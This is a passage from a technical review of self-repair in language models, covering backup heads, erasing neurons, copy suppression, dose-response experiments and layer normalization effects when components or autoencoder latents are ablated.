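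The ablation was repeated with the backup heads held at their clean outputs, to test whether those heads protect the answer. The heads were chosen on one set of prompts and tested on 2,000 new ones in six Pythia models, with roughly the same amount of direct contribution removed from each. All values are in logits, and negative harm means that the model favored the right name more strongly than before.

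| Pythia model | Deficit | Net response of other attention heads | Harm | Harm with backup heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | 1.11 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models slightly overcompensate for the damage, while the three larger ones retain more than half of it. Holding the backup heads fixed increased the damage at every model size, even though take-over looks negligible from 2.8B upward when judged by the net response. In the 12B model, holding them fixed added 0.30 logits of damage, about four times the net response of 0.07.

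One possible reason is that some heads in the larger models help more after the ablation while others help less, so the changes offset each other in the sum. This is plausible because many more heads are involved in the larger models. A single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, but it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested the idea. The extra harm also includes the effects of whatever later components do when the backup heads can't respond, so it doesn't measure take-over alone.

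Given the trend with size, percentages from small models may not apply to large ones. But the trend was measured on only one task. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, so larger models don't always compensate weakly.

### Explanations for take-over

A language model never loses an attention head in normal use, so protection against such a loss looks like a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues point out. This raises the question of why training would produce it.

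Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads may result from *dropout*, a training method that sets random activations to zero at each step and so favors models that don't rely on any single unit. But take-over doesn't require dropout, because McGrath and colleagues found it in Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without dropout or any method that skips layers at random. Dropout might still have made GPT-2's backups stronger. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this.

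McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, and that models that can tolerate this do better during training. They call this "natural dropout" and say it is conjecture. They give no direct evidence that such breakages happen, or happen often enough to matter.

The conjecture also assumes that robustness was useful at some point, and it may not have been. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences, using only intact sequences. The models often continued a sequence correctly even when some of its numbers were corrupted. Corrupted input is a different problem from a missing component, but these models could often handle damage that was absent from their training data.

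Another possibility is that backups exist because they serve other functions. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but that components can easily overlap on a narrow task. Two heads may behave differently across text in general but the same way on sentences about Mary and John. The mixed behavior of the eight backups fits this, and Rushing and Nanda report that some backups move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. Overlap explains why other heads can do the name movers' job, but not why they do it on this task only when the name movers are ablated.

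*Iterative inference* is also a proposed explanation for why later heads take over. On this hypothesis, each layer corrects the remaining errors in the residual stream's estimate of the answer. Many heads can move names, and the first one to find the cue moves the name and probably leaves a signal that this has been done. If researchers ablate that head, the cue remains but the signal is missing, so a later head moves the name instead. If this is right, take-over requires no special training for robustness, because the later head is working as it normally does.

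Some evidence for this comes from outside ablation. Researchers who apply the logit lens after each layer see the right answer build up gradually, with contributions from many components. Models also tolerate changes to the order of their layers, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts as a form of self-repair. Garg and Beck cite a 2024 experiment by Lad and colleagues in which deleting or swapping middle layers preserved 72 to 95% of predictions. These results are roughly what one would expect if each layer made a small correction to a shared draft of the answer.

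Rushing and Nanda tested whether a head's output signals that its task is already done, which would lead heads that read it to contribute less. They added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less, and the contribution of one head in GPT-2 Medium fell further as they added more of its own output, as the hypothesis predicts. Normalization may be the cause instead, because a large addition to the stream also changes the normalization of everything else the head reads. Other heads contributed more, contrary to the hypothesis.

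In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. So both groups respond to something in that stream. But this swap has the same effect as zeroing every attention head and MLP between the two groups, which makes it a larger ablation than the one it is supposed to explain.

The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that later components don't make up for the loss of *previous-token heads*, which copy information from the token before, or of *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. They suggest that some tasks are so basic that models have dedicated heads for them, and that others take too many steps for several layers to repeat. Their example of a task with too many steps is the one performed by the heads that steer attention away from "John".

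A test by Gupta and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that backup heads respond directly to a missing "Mary" or a missing sign. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from what the backup heads read, while every other component still received it. The backup heads' contributions should then have increased, but they barely changed or fell slightly. The backup heads responded only when the researchers removed the output from the whole model. Either another component must detect the loss first and pass that information on, or the backup heads must be responding to a broader change in the stream.

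Using iterative inference to explain self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda do, also risks being circular, because *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. Independent support for the explanation has to come from other evidence, such as the heads that respond to their own output.

If some version of this explanation is right, whether later heads take over after a latent is ablated should depend on what the latent represents. Suppose one latent at the end of the sentence represents "Mary" as the answer. Ablating it removes the result but leaves the cue and the name itself, so a later head could produce the result again. Suppose another latent represents the fact that "John" has occurred twice. Ablating it removes the cue, so later heads that depend on that cue would have nothing to act on. The first latent could then have a smaller total effect than the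 second, even if the model relies on both in the clean run.

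## Later components that oppose what the latent writes

Under erasure, a later component can make up for an ablation by subtracting less than it did in the clean run, without supplying anything that was lost.

Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with partial erasure. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that depends on it adds $-0.7x$, so together they add $0.3x$. Zero-ablating the early component removes its $x$, and the later component's $-0.7x$ may disappear with it. The logit then falls by only $0.3x$, although the early component's direct effect was $x$:

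$$\text{self-repair} = -0.3x - (-x) = 0.7x$$

They call this weakening of erasure *anti-erasure*. Take-over could produce the same drop and the same self-repair, but the two components would then together add $x$ in the clean run instead of $0.3x$.

A later component can have a direct effect opposite in sign to a latent's without erasing what the latent writes. Suppose an earlier component causes the latent to add $x$ to a logit and the later component to subtract $0.7x$. Ablating the latent then leaves the $-0.7x$ in place, and the logit falls by the full $x$. The direct effects in the clean run would be the same if the later component were erasing the latent's output, so researchers have to intervene to tell the two cases apart.

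### Erasure by single neurons

McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible. This is possible because an MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons write, so each neuron has its own direct effect. They started with head L10H11 of Pythia-160M (layer 10, head 11, counting from zero), which comes just before the last MLP layer. They ablated the head and kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most. On each of these tokens, they identified the neuron that compensated most.

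On most of these tokens, the neuron had opposed the correct token in the clean run and opposed it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always supported the correct token. Someone who looked only at the layer's total would see support that grew after the ablation, and could easily mistake it for take-over. (The selection probably exaggerates the pattern, because the neuron with the largest rise is likely to be one that started low.)

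To measure how much single neurons matter, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest and ranked the neurons of the final MLP layer separately on each token. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the top-ranked neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 on more than 40% of these tokens.

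In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, most of the top-ranked neurons were erasers, meaning they typically opposed the correct token in the clean run. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron was an eraser. The next few neurons also compensated, but probably by adding support for the correct token.

The top few neurons often add up to nearly all of the layer's compensation, which makes the process look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that 40% of the layer's neurons change by small amounts that mostly cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons account for only about half of the total change when the sizes of increases and decreases are added together.

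Different neurons compensate on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which the model compensated most for L10H11 and listed the ten most helpful neurons for each. No neuron was on more than 16% of the lists. The same neurons often recurred within a single prompt, though this is only an informal observation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may be *suppression neurons*, which lower the logits of a group of related tokens, so different neurons would oppose different answers.

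These experiments ablated attention heads. If the erasing neurons also vary between prompts when a latent is ablated, a researcher who wants to freeze them can't use one list for all prompts.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase. The best-understood example is head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the two heads that oppose the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. *Copy Suppression* describes its behavior on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", because words that have occurred once often occur again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

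The researchers confirmed this in the head's weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens the head suppresses most. When they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a confident prediction of that token, the best-matching key was the token's own 96% of the time. When they kept only the head's attention to predicted tokens and its suppression of them, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

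L10H7 lowers the model's average prediction error on ordinary text even when nothing has been ablated, so its compensation looks like a side effect. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", L10H7 attends less to "Mary" and suppresses it less.

In GPT-2 Small, the two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 39% of the compensation from later attention heads after the researchers ablated the name movers, excluding compensation from MLPs and normalization. Backup heads supplied much of the rest. When a name mover promotes "Mary", suppressing heads attend to "Mary" more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name mover reverses both changes. Since suppressing heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to and backup heads raise it, both reversals raise the logit for "Mary".

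By this mechanism, later heads should suppress a word already in the context when a latent's decoder vector promotes it, and ablating the latent should reduce that suppression. But the tokens a latent promotes would only roughly predict how much suppression to expect. When the researchers removed the name's unembedding direction from the later heads' input, most backup heads responded much as before. That direction also explained only part of the suppressing heads' behavior, so the heads must also read something else in the name movers' output.

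Copy suppression can also compensate for the loss of a suppressor. When head L10H7 is ablated, the copied word keeps its high logit, and head L11H10 often suppresses it more strongly. So ablating a component that lowers a logit can change that logit less than the component's direct effect suggests.

In Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output from the suppressing heads' input alone. The suppressing heads then suppressed the right name less, whereas the same kind of removal had barely affected the backup heads. This is good evidence of erasure, since the suppressing heads depend directly on the signal they suppress.

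In Pythia-410M, the suppressing heads reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the clean run, equal to a quarter of the final gap between the two names. In the 12B model they reduce it by 0.2 logits, or 5% of the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression serves as self-correction in small models. When they applied the logit lens after each layer, the four smaller models favored the right name more strongly partway through than at the end. This excess and the suppression tend to grow together during training, but nobody has manipulated one to see whether the other changes. The excess disappears when they compare the right name with the average of all other tokens, so it may be specific to the comparison between the two names.

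The table uses the same experiment in which Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model. *Release* is how much the suppressing heads' opposition fell. The last column gives the extra harm from holding the suppressing heads at their clean outputs when the backup heads were already frozen.

| Pythia model | Release (logits) | Extra harm from also freezing the suppressing heads (logits) |
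|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 0.94 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The 1B model is an exception. Its suppressing heads did not reduce their suppression after the ablation, yet freezing them lowered the prediction by 0.94 logits. This is probably because a single backup head restores the prediction so well that the suppressing heads continue to oppose it strongly. When the backup head is frozen, the prediction weakens and the suppressing heads oppose it less. A small drop in suppression after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the model has little suppression to remove, because one kind of compensation can hide another.

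### The dose experiments

Ahmad and colleagues think copy suppression and erasing neurons are examples of something more general. They argue that later components always respond to an earlier signal at a fixed rate, and that an ablation only exposes this response.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the signal and without it, so it can't reliably distinguish a component that switches on below some threshold from one that responds steadily. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps and measured the response at each step.

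In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that has the same wording except for the claimed fact, and kept only the pairs where the model judged both statements correctly. The earlier signal came from the one or two "core" neurons that carry about half of the judgment in each model.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. If an experimenter fixes the neuron at the value $v$, the *dose* is

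$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean value. A dose of 0 sets it midway between that value and its value on the partner prompt, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to the partner prompt's value, and doses below −1 push it past that value.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues also changed one later unit to the value it takes on the partner prompt. They took this value from a run in which the core neuron received the mirror-image dose, so that the two prompts were equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. The unit's contribution $E$ is the amount by which this change reduced the model's preference for the right verdict. A negative $E$ means the unit opposes the right verdict. Unlike a direct effect, $E$ includes whatever the remaining layers do with the unit's output.

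They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term is what the unit contributes when the core signal is neutral. The slope $\gamma$ is how much that contribution changes with the signal. A unit with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which contributes more to the right verdict as the signal weakens.

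For instance, one late neuron in Gemma-2-9B promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, its fitted line has an own term of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73, which predicts contributions of −1.06 logits in the clean run, −0.33 at the neutral dose and +0.40 after a full swap. The measured contributions were −1.42 in the clean run and +0.47 after the full swap, so the line gets the direction right and the size roughly right. Ahmad and colleagues chose this neuron as an example because it fits well, although they also found clear curvature in its response.

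### Evidence for a fixed response

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Of these, 54 were MLP neurons and 16 were single output channels of attention heads. The other 11 were singular directions, which come from decomposing a weight matrix into separate input and output directions.

They report that 68 of the 81 units follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The test used for this count checks only whether a unit's slope differs reliably from zero, so a unit with a curved response can pass. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

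To test whether the responses are straight, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Joining neighboring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the squared error of the fitted lines, and a curve through the three original points did better still. The responses are therefore smooth but only approximately straight. This still counts against most of these units being sharp switches, because a switch's response would stay flat and then jump.

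Instruction tuning doesn't cause the response, because the base versions of the models show it too. The same units also reacted when Ahmad and colleagues disturbed the model with a quite different, learned method. Normalization explained little of the response the team audited.

These units vary greatly in how much they matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the core neurons reduced the preference for the right verdict by 10.3 logits, summed over a true and a false statement, while one counterweight's contribution rose from −5.7 to −1.0. In Llama-3-8B, the preference fell by 4.1 logits, and the contribution of the neuron that Ahmad and colleagues feature rose from −0.10 to +0.04. Such effects don't simply add up, but this Llama neuron can hardly be doing much repair, so a reliable slope may be far too small to matter to the output.

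Ahmad and colleagues left out units without readable vocabulary, which might behave differently. All the results come from one true-or-false task and one token position, where the model outputs its answer.

### The test on GPT-2 Small

The Mary-and-John task offered a fairer test, because other researchers had already chosen the heads. Ahmad and colleagues made each pair of prompts by swapping the two names, and treated two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in the last two layers that could respond, seven had reliable slopes and little curvature in their responses, and all seven slopes were negative. As expected, none of the heads that come too early to respond had a reliable slope. This separation is a little fragile, because when the fit leaves out the clean run, one of the early heads gains a reliable slope and two of the later heads lose theirs.

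L10H7, a copy-suppression head that researchers already knew about, opposes the latent most strongly. Its slope is −0.89, seven times as large as the next one. The other suppressing head, L11H10, at first seemed not to respond linearly; its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Its response became nearly linear when Ahmad and colleagues swapped L10H7 along with the name movers, because L10H7 had been changing the signal that reached L11H10.

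Five of the seven heads are backup heads, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that their backup behavior is the release of an opposition that was already present. The slopes don't fully support that conclusion. One of the seven, L10H0, is a name mover, which by Wang and colleagues' definition supports the right name in the clean run. Its negative slope means that it helps more when the other name movers help less. A head can do that without ever opposing the answer, as when it takes over in proportion to the help that is lost.

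This also explains how the result can be consistent with the measurements from Pythia. In the 1B and 1.4B models, Gupta and colleagues found almost no release from the suppressing heads but strong compensation from other attention heads. They sorted heads by whether the heads suppress copied names, whereas Ahmad and colleagues sorted them by slope. A backup head with a negative slope would therefore count as backup for Gupta and colleagues and as a counterweight for Ahmad and colleagues. The two studies would disagree only if the backup heads stayed inactive until the damage passed some threshold, and Gupta and colleagues' totals can't show whether they did.

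Ahmad and colleagues say they would be wrong in any setting where a component barely responds to the signal in the clean model but becomes active under ablation. They don't claim to have ruled this out beyond the cases they measured.

### Applying the dose formula to a latent

None of the dose experiments used latents, so what follows is an inference from the formula. It carries over easily, because a latent, like an MLP neuron, writes a fixed vector multiplied by an activation. Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, which gives

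$$\lambda = \frac{a + a'}{a' - a}$$

The dose depends on what the latent does on the partner prompt as well as on the prompt under study:

| Activation on the prompt | Activation on the partner | Dose of zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 6 | −7 |
| 6 | 8 | +7 |
| 8 | 8 | undefined |

If the latent fires on one prompt and is silent on its partner, zero ablation is a full swap, or a dose of −1, because it sets the latent to its value on the partner prompt. This is true whether the latent fires at 2 or at 8. It should usually be the case for a sparse latent when the two prompts differ in the concept it detects.

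Under the law, ablation changes a later unit's contribution by $\gamma(\lambda - 1)$. A full swap changes it by $-2\gamma$, which is an increase for a counterweight and twice the change from moving the latent to the neutral midpoint. So even in the simplest case, zero ablation reverses the difference between the two prompts on the prompt under study, instead of only removing it.

A latent that fires at 8 on one prompt and 6 on its partner is harder to handle. Zero ablation on the first prompt subtracts 8, which is four times the difference of 2 that a swap would remove, and gives a dose of −7. Ahmad and colleagues tested doses as low as −7 on GPT-2 Small, but the responses flattened out beyond −1, and they claim the straight line only for doses between −1 and +1, so the law can't predict what this ablation would do. On the partner prompt, zero ablation gives a dose of +7, because it moves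 the latent from 6 to 0, away from the 8 that a swap would give it. The two doses average to zero even though neither run is close to neutral.

Mean ablation can go wrong in the same way. In GPT-2 Small, it gave both core name movers a typical dose close to zero, but for one of them the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs. The dose becomes large when the two prompts differ only slightly, and the experimenter doesn't notice because the replacement value looks ordinary.

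The formula has another limitation for latents because the dose experiments treated the two prompts as mirror images, whereas zero ablation gives the latent the same value on both. If an experimenter ablates the latent on both prompts and then measures a later unit by swapping that unit's value between them, the two doses cancel in Ahmad and colleagues' extension of the law. The slope drops out and leaves only the unit's own term, so the counterweight would look as it does at a neutral dose, whatever the table gives for each prompt alone.

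A single latent may also carry only part of a signal. In the models with two core neurons, changing both moved the later units more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the neuron left unchanged in the single-neuron tests, which still carried part of the signal. If several latents carry the same information, ablating one could leave most of the opposition in place.

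Researchers could use the weights to make a first guess at which later units might oppose a latent. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that each core neuron writes with the input weights of every later unit. Closer alignment was associated with steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The same calculation could use a latent's decoder vector instead of the neuron's output vector. But the alignment doesn't show whether a unit is a relay or a counterweight, and for MLP neurons it misses any influence that travels through attention patterns.

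An experimenter can also choose the dose instead of using the one that zero ablation gives. For the latent that fires at 8 and 6 on the two prompts, setting it to 7 gives a neutral dose and setting it to 6 gives a full swap. Marks and colleagues take the value from a matched prompt, which always gives a dose of −1 as long as the latent's activation differs between the two prompts. If a prompt has no natural partner, the ablation's dose is undefined because there is no contrast to measure it against.

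## Layer normalization as a source of compensation

An ablation can cause compensation even when every later attention head and MLP produces the same output as in the clean run. Ablation usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have more influence on the logits. Interpretability researchers often treat normalization as a technicality, and Rushing and Nanda originally expected nearly all self-repair to come from heads and MLPs.

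### Dividing by a smaller number

Let $r$ be the final residual stream at one position, and let $w$ be a token's unembedding column multiplied by the normalization's gain. $S$ is the normalization scale in the clean run and $S'$ the scale after the ablation. The clean logit is $r \cdot w / S$. If the ablation changes the stream by $\Delta$ and later components don't respond, the new logit is $(r \cdot w + \Delta \cdot w)/S'$. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

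$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE = \Delta \cdot w / S$ is the change in direct effect at the clean scale. The first term rescales the logit that the model already had, and the second rescales the loss. (LayerNorm's learned bias reaches the logits without passing through the division, so "logit" here excludes it.)

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablated component's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Then

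$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

Based on the direct effect, the logit should fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, and the component contributed only a thirtieth of the logit.

Subtracting $\Delta DE$ from both sides gives the self-repair due to normalization when the component's direct effect drops to zero:

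$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} - DE)$$

In the example this is 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29. At a ratio of about 1.034 it would be 0.5, and the logit wouldn't change. At higher ratios, ablating a helpful component raises the logit.

A change in the normalization scale can't restore the information that the ablation removed. With RMSNorm, it multiplies every logit by the same number, so it never changes which token ranks first. If the ablation has already moved the correct token to second place, dividing by a smaller scale only increases the top token's lead.

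The amount of compensation also depends on what the experimenter measures. In the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 Small's average gap between the two names is 3.56 logits. A ratio of 1.02 adds about 0.07 to that gap, but 0.30 to a single logit of 15. Experiments that compare two plausible answers should therefore show less compensation from normalization than experiments that measure one logit against the vocabulary average.

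### How much one latent can shrink the stream

Ablating a latent subtracts $f\,d$, its activation times its decoder vector. If $d$ has length one and later layers write the same as before, the squared length of the final stream becomes

$$\lVert r - f\,d \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d) + f^2$$

Removing the latent shortens the stream when $r \cdot d$ is greater than $f/2$. The latent itself contributes $f$ to $r \cdot d$, and everything else in the stream contributes the rest. The stream therefore gets shorter unless the other contributions total $-f/2$ or less.

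If the latent is orthogonal to everything else and holds a share $p$ of the final stream's squared length, the ratio is

$$\frac{S}{S'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}$$

At 4% this comes to about 1.02, and at 1% it is about 1.005. (For LayerNorm, the lengths are those after subtracting the mean.)

A latent's decoder vector often overlaps with other vectors in the residual stream, and this overlap can matter more than the latent's own size. The table holds the logit at 15 and the direct effect at 0.5, for a latent with an activation of 20 in a residual stream with a norm of 100.

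| Contribution of everything else along $d$ | $r \cdot d$ | $S/S'$ | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 40 | 1.066 | +0.46 |
| 0 | 20 | 1.021 | −0.20 |
| −10 | 10 | 1.000 | −0.50 |
| −15 | 5 | 0.990 | −0.64 |

In the first row, other components write in the same direction as the latent, and removing the latent raises the logit it supported. The last row could arise from erasure, where later components cancel most of what the latent wrote. If those components keep writing the same output after the ablation, the residual stream ends up longer than before. Real erasers would probably respond to the ablation by writing less, which would remove much of the extra length.

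A share of 4% is probably high for an ordinary latent. If 300 orthogonal latents shared the stream's squared length equally, each would hold about 0.33%, for a ratio of about 1.0017. A latent from the middle of the model would hold even less by the end, because the stream's length grows roughly exponentially over the layers. But most latents also have small direct effects. If $p$ is the latent's share of the squared length and $q$ is its share of the logit, and both are small, normalization restores a fraction of approximately $p/(2q)$ of the direct effect. A latent with 0.33% of the squared length and 0.5% of the logit would get back a third of its direct effect, even though the change in scale is tiny.

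The analysis above assumes that later layers write the same output after the ablation as before. For a latent in the middle of the model, they probably won't, partly because each attention layer and MLP normalizes its own input. Removing the latent changes these normalization scales too, which can magnify everything else the later layers read. The usual breakdown of self-repair by component attributes the resulting changes in output to the attention heads and MLPs, even though normalization started them.

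*Conditional Co-Ablation* indicates the size of this effect for attention heads. When the name movers in GPT-2 Small are missing, the backup heads become more important. Freezing the scale of every LayerNorm reduced that growth in importance by about a fifth, from 0.076 to 0.062. It also made the backups easier to find, with a known backup ranking above another head 98% of the time instead of 94%.

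The final layer norm's scale at a token depends only on the residual stream at that token, so ablating a latent that is active only on an earlier name can't directly change the scale at the answer position. It can change the scales at the name's position, and therefore how strongly later heads pick up the other information stored there.

### Measurements on attention heads

Ablating a head in the last layer of a Pythia model nearly isolates the effect of layer normalization, because only the final normalization can change in response. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head in Pythia-160M on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above one on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

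They chose this head because it shows the effect well, and the choice of tokens probably strengthens it. A head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, especially when several components promote the same token. Removing that output then shortens the stream considerably, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length.

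Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. The ablation method doesn't always matter this much. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, all three kinds of ablation changed the layer normalization scale by similar amounts.

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the residual stream's norm the most. That advice is less useful for sparse latents, because the three ablation methods are nearly the same for them.

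Rushing and Nanda estimated the effect across models by dividing the self-repair due to normalization by the ablated head's direct effect on each token. The average was around 30% in many layers, but it covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects, and each percentage was limited to between 0 and 100.

Because of the cap, the 30% could mean that normalization restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. Rushing and Nanda mention a version of the second reading, because the normalization term is often larger than the direct effect. Counting negative values as zero also hides tokens where the change in scale made the loss worse. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists and is sizable, not as a precise measurement.

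They also describe normalization as explaining up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity from 30% of the direct effect. If a head gets back 60% of its direct effect and normalization supplies 30 of those 60 points, normalization accounts for half of the self-repair. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, normalization supplied about 0.14 of 0.97 logits of repair, or 14%. However, they measured the gap between two names' logits, which a change of scale affects less than it would a single logit.

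### An audit with a much smaller figure

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to renormalization. In their dose experiments, later neurons opposed the right verdict less when the signal from the core neurons weakened. To test whether a change in the final scale could explain this, they measured the scale on 50 prompt pairs in each of three models and calculated how much of the change in one opposing neuron per model the scale alone could have caused.

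The 4.5% came from the most extreme dose. For an ordinary swap with the partner prompt's values, the maximum was 0.6%. In half of the listed cases, the change in scale would have moved the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction.

This figure and the 30% measure different things. Rushing and Nanda measured the scale's effect on the whole logit, as a fraction of the removed head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on one later neuron's contribution, as a fraction of the change in that contribution. If a neuron contributes −1.42 logits, a ratio of 1.02 only changes this to about −1.45, slightly increasing its opposition.

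On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposition (−1.42) to support (+0.47) after the swap. A change in scale can't explain this, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. The audit is convincing on this point, but it doesn't show that the scale had little effect on the verdict. On false statements in the same model, $S/S'$ was 1.08 after the swap, and the model still preferred the right verdict by 2.80 logits. At the clean scale, that preference would have been roughly 2.6 logits.

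The interventions also differ, because a swap replaces one value with another and doesn't have to shorten the stream. After the ordinary swap, the average ratio was between 0.99 and 1.08, depending on the model and on whether the statements were true or false. At the most extreme dose, it fell as low as 0.89 in Qwen2.5-7B because the enlarged replacement made the stream longer.

Ahmad and colleagues say that deletion shrinks the residual stream and that their audit doesn't apply to deletions. Zero-ablating a latent is a deletion, so Rushing and Nanda's result is the better guide to what happens when researchers remove a latent, even though it comes from experiments on whole attention heads.

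### Entropy neurons and nullspace latents

The change in scale described so far is a side effect of removing a component, but for some components, changing the scale is their main effect in the clean run.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied *entropy neurons*, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model prefers. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it barely affect the output of the unembedding matrix. These directions form an effective *null space*, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to it.

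Writing to the null space increases the norm of the residual stream without favoring any token. Layer normalization then divides the stream by a larger number, which moves the logits closer together. The predicted probabilities become more spread out, so their *entropy* rises, but the most likely token usually stays the same.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean on 25,600 tokens. They measured how much the prediction error changed, first with the normalization scale free to change and then with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B.

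For such a neuron $\Delta DE$ is close to zero, and the formula reduces to

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit}$$

If removing the neuron gives a ratio of 1.05, a token's lead of 4 logits over the next-highest token grows to 4.2, and the odds between them rise from about 55:1 to 67:1. The standard definition would count the entire change as self-repair, even though the neuron contributed almost nothing to the logit and the model has not compensated for any loss.

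Sun and colleagues found similar behavior in autoencoder latents. They studied about 16,000 latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, where only the final normalization comes between the latents and the unembedding. For each latent, they calculated how much of its encoder weight vector lies along the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least. The score was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. They call the remaining 65 or so *nullspace-aligned*. Three-quarters of these are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

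They then took the latents that scored above 0.3, keeping only one from each pair with nearly opposite directions, and removed each one's direction from the stream on 10,000 tokens. Some of these ablations changed the output's entropy much more than ablating randomly chosen latents did. Latent 14325 stood out. It forms an opposite pair with latent 13748, and the pair's combined activation closely tracks the model's output entropy.

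Ablating this pair made the model more confident, as one would expect if the stream became shorter. When Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm scale, the effect was much smaller. So most of the pair's effect on confidence runs through the scale, as it does for entropy neurons. (The selection used encoder weights, which determine what a latent reads, not what it writes. The result with the frozen scale is better evidence that the pair writes to the null space.)

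The direct effect understates the influence of a latent that acts mainly through the layer normalization scale, because the decoder-to-logit formula holds that scale fixed. The formula gives such a latent almost no influence, and the tokens the latent appears to promote are mostly odd ones that the model rarely saw in training. Freezing the scale to remove compensation would also remove most of the latent's effect.

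Some nullspace-aligned latents had negligible effects on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these may track something else. The experiment measured output entropy, so it doesn't show how much normalization compensates for ablating an ordinary latent that promotes particular tokens.

### Models without LayerNorm

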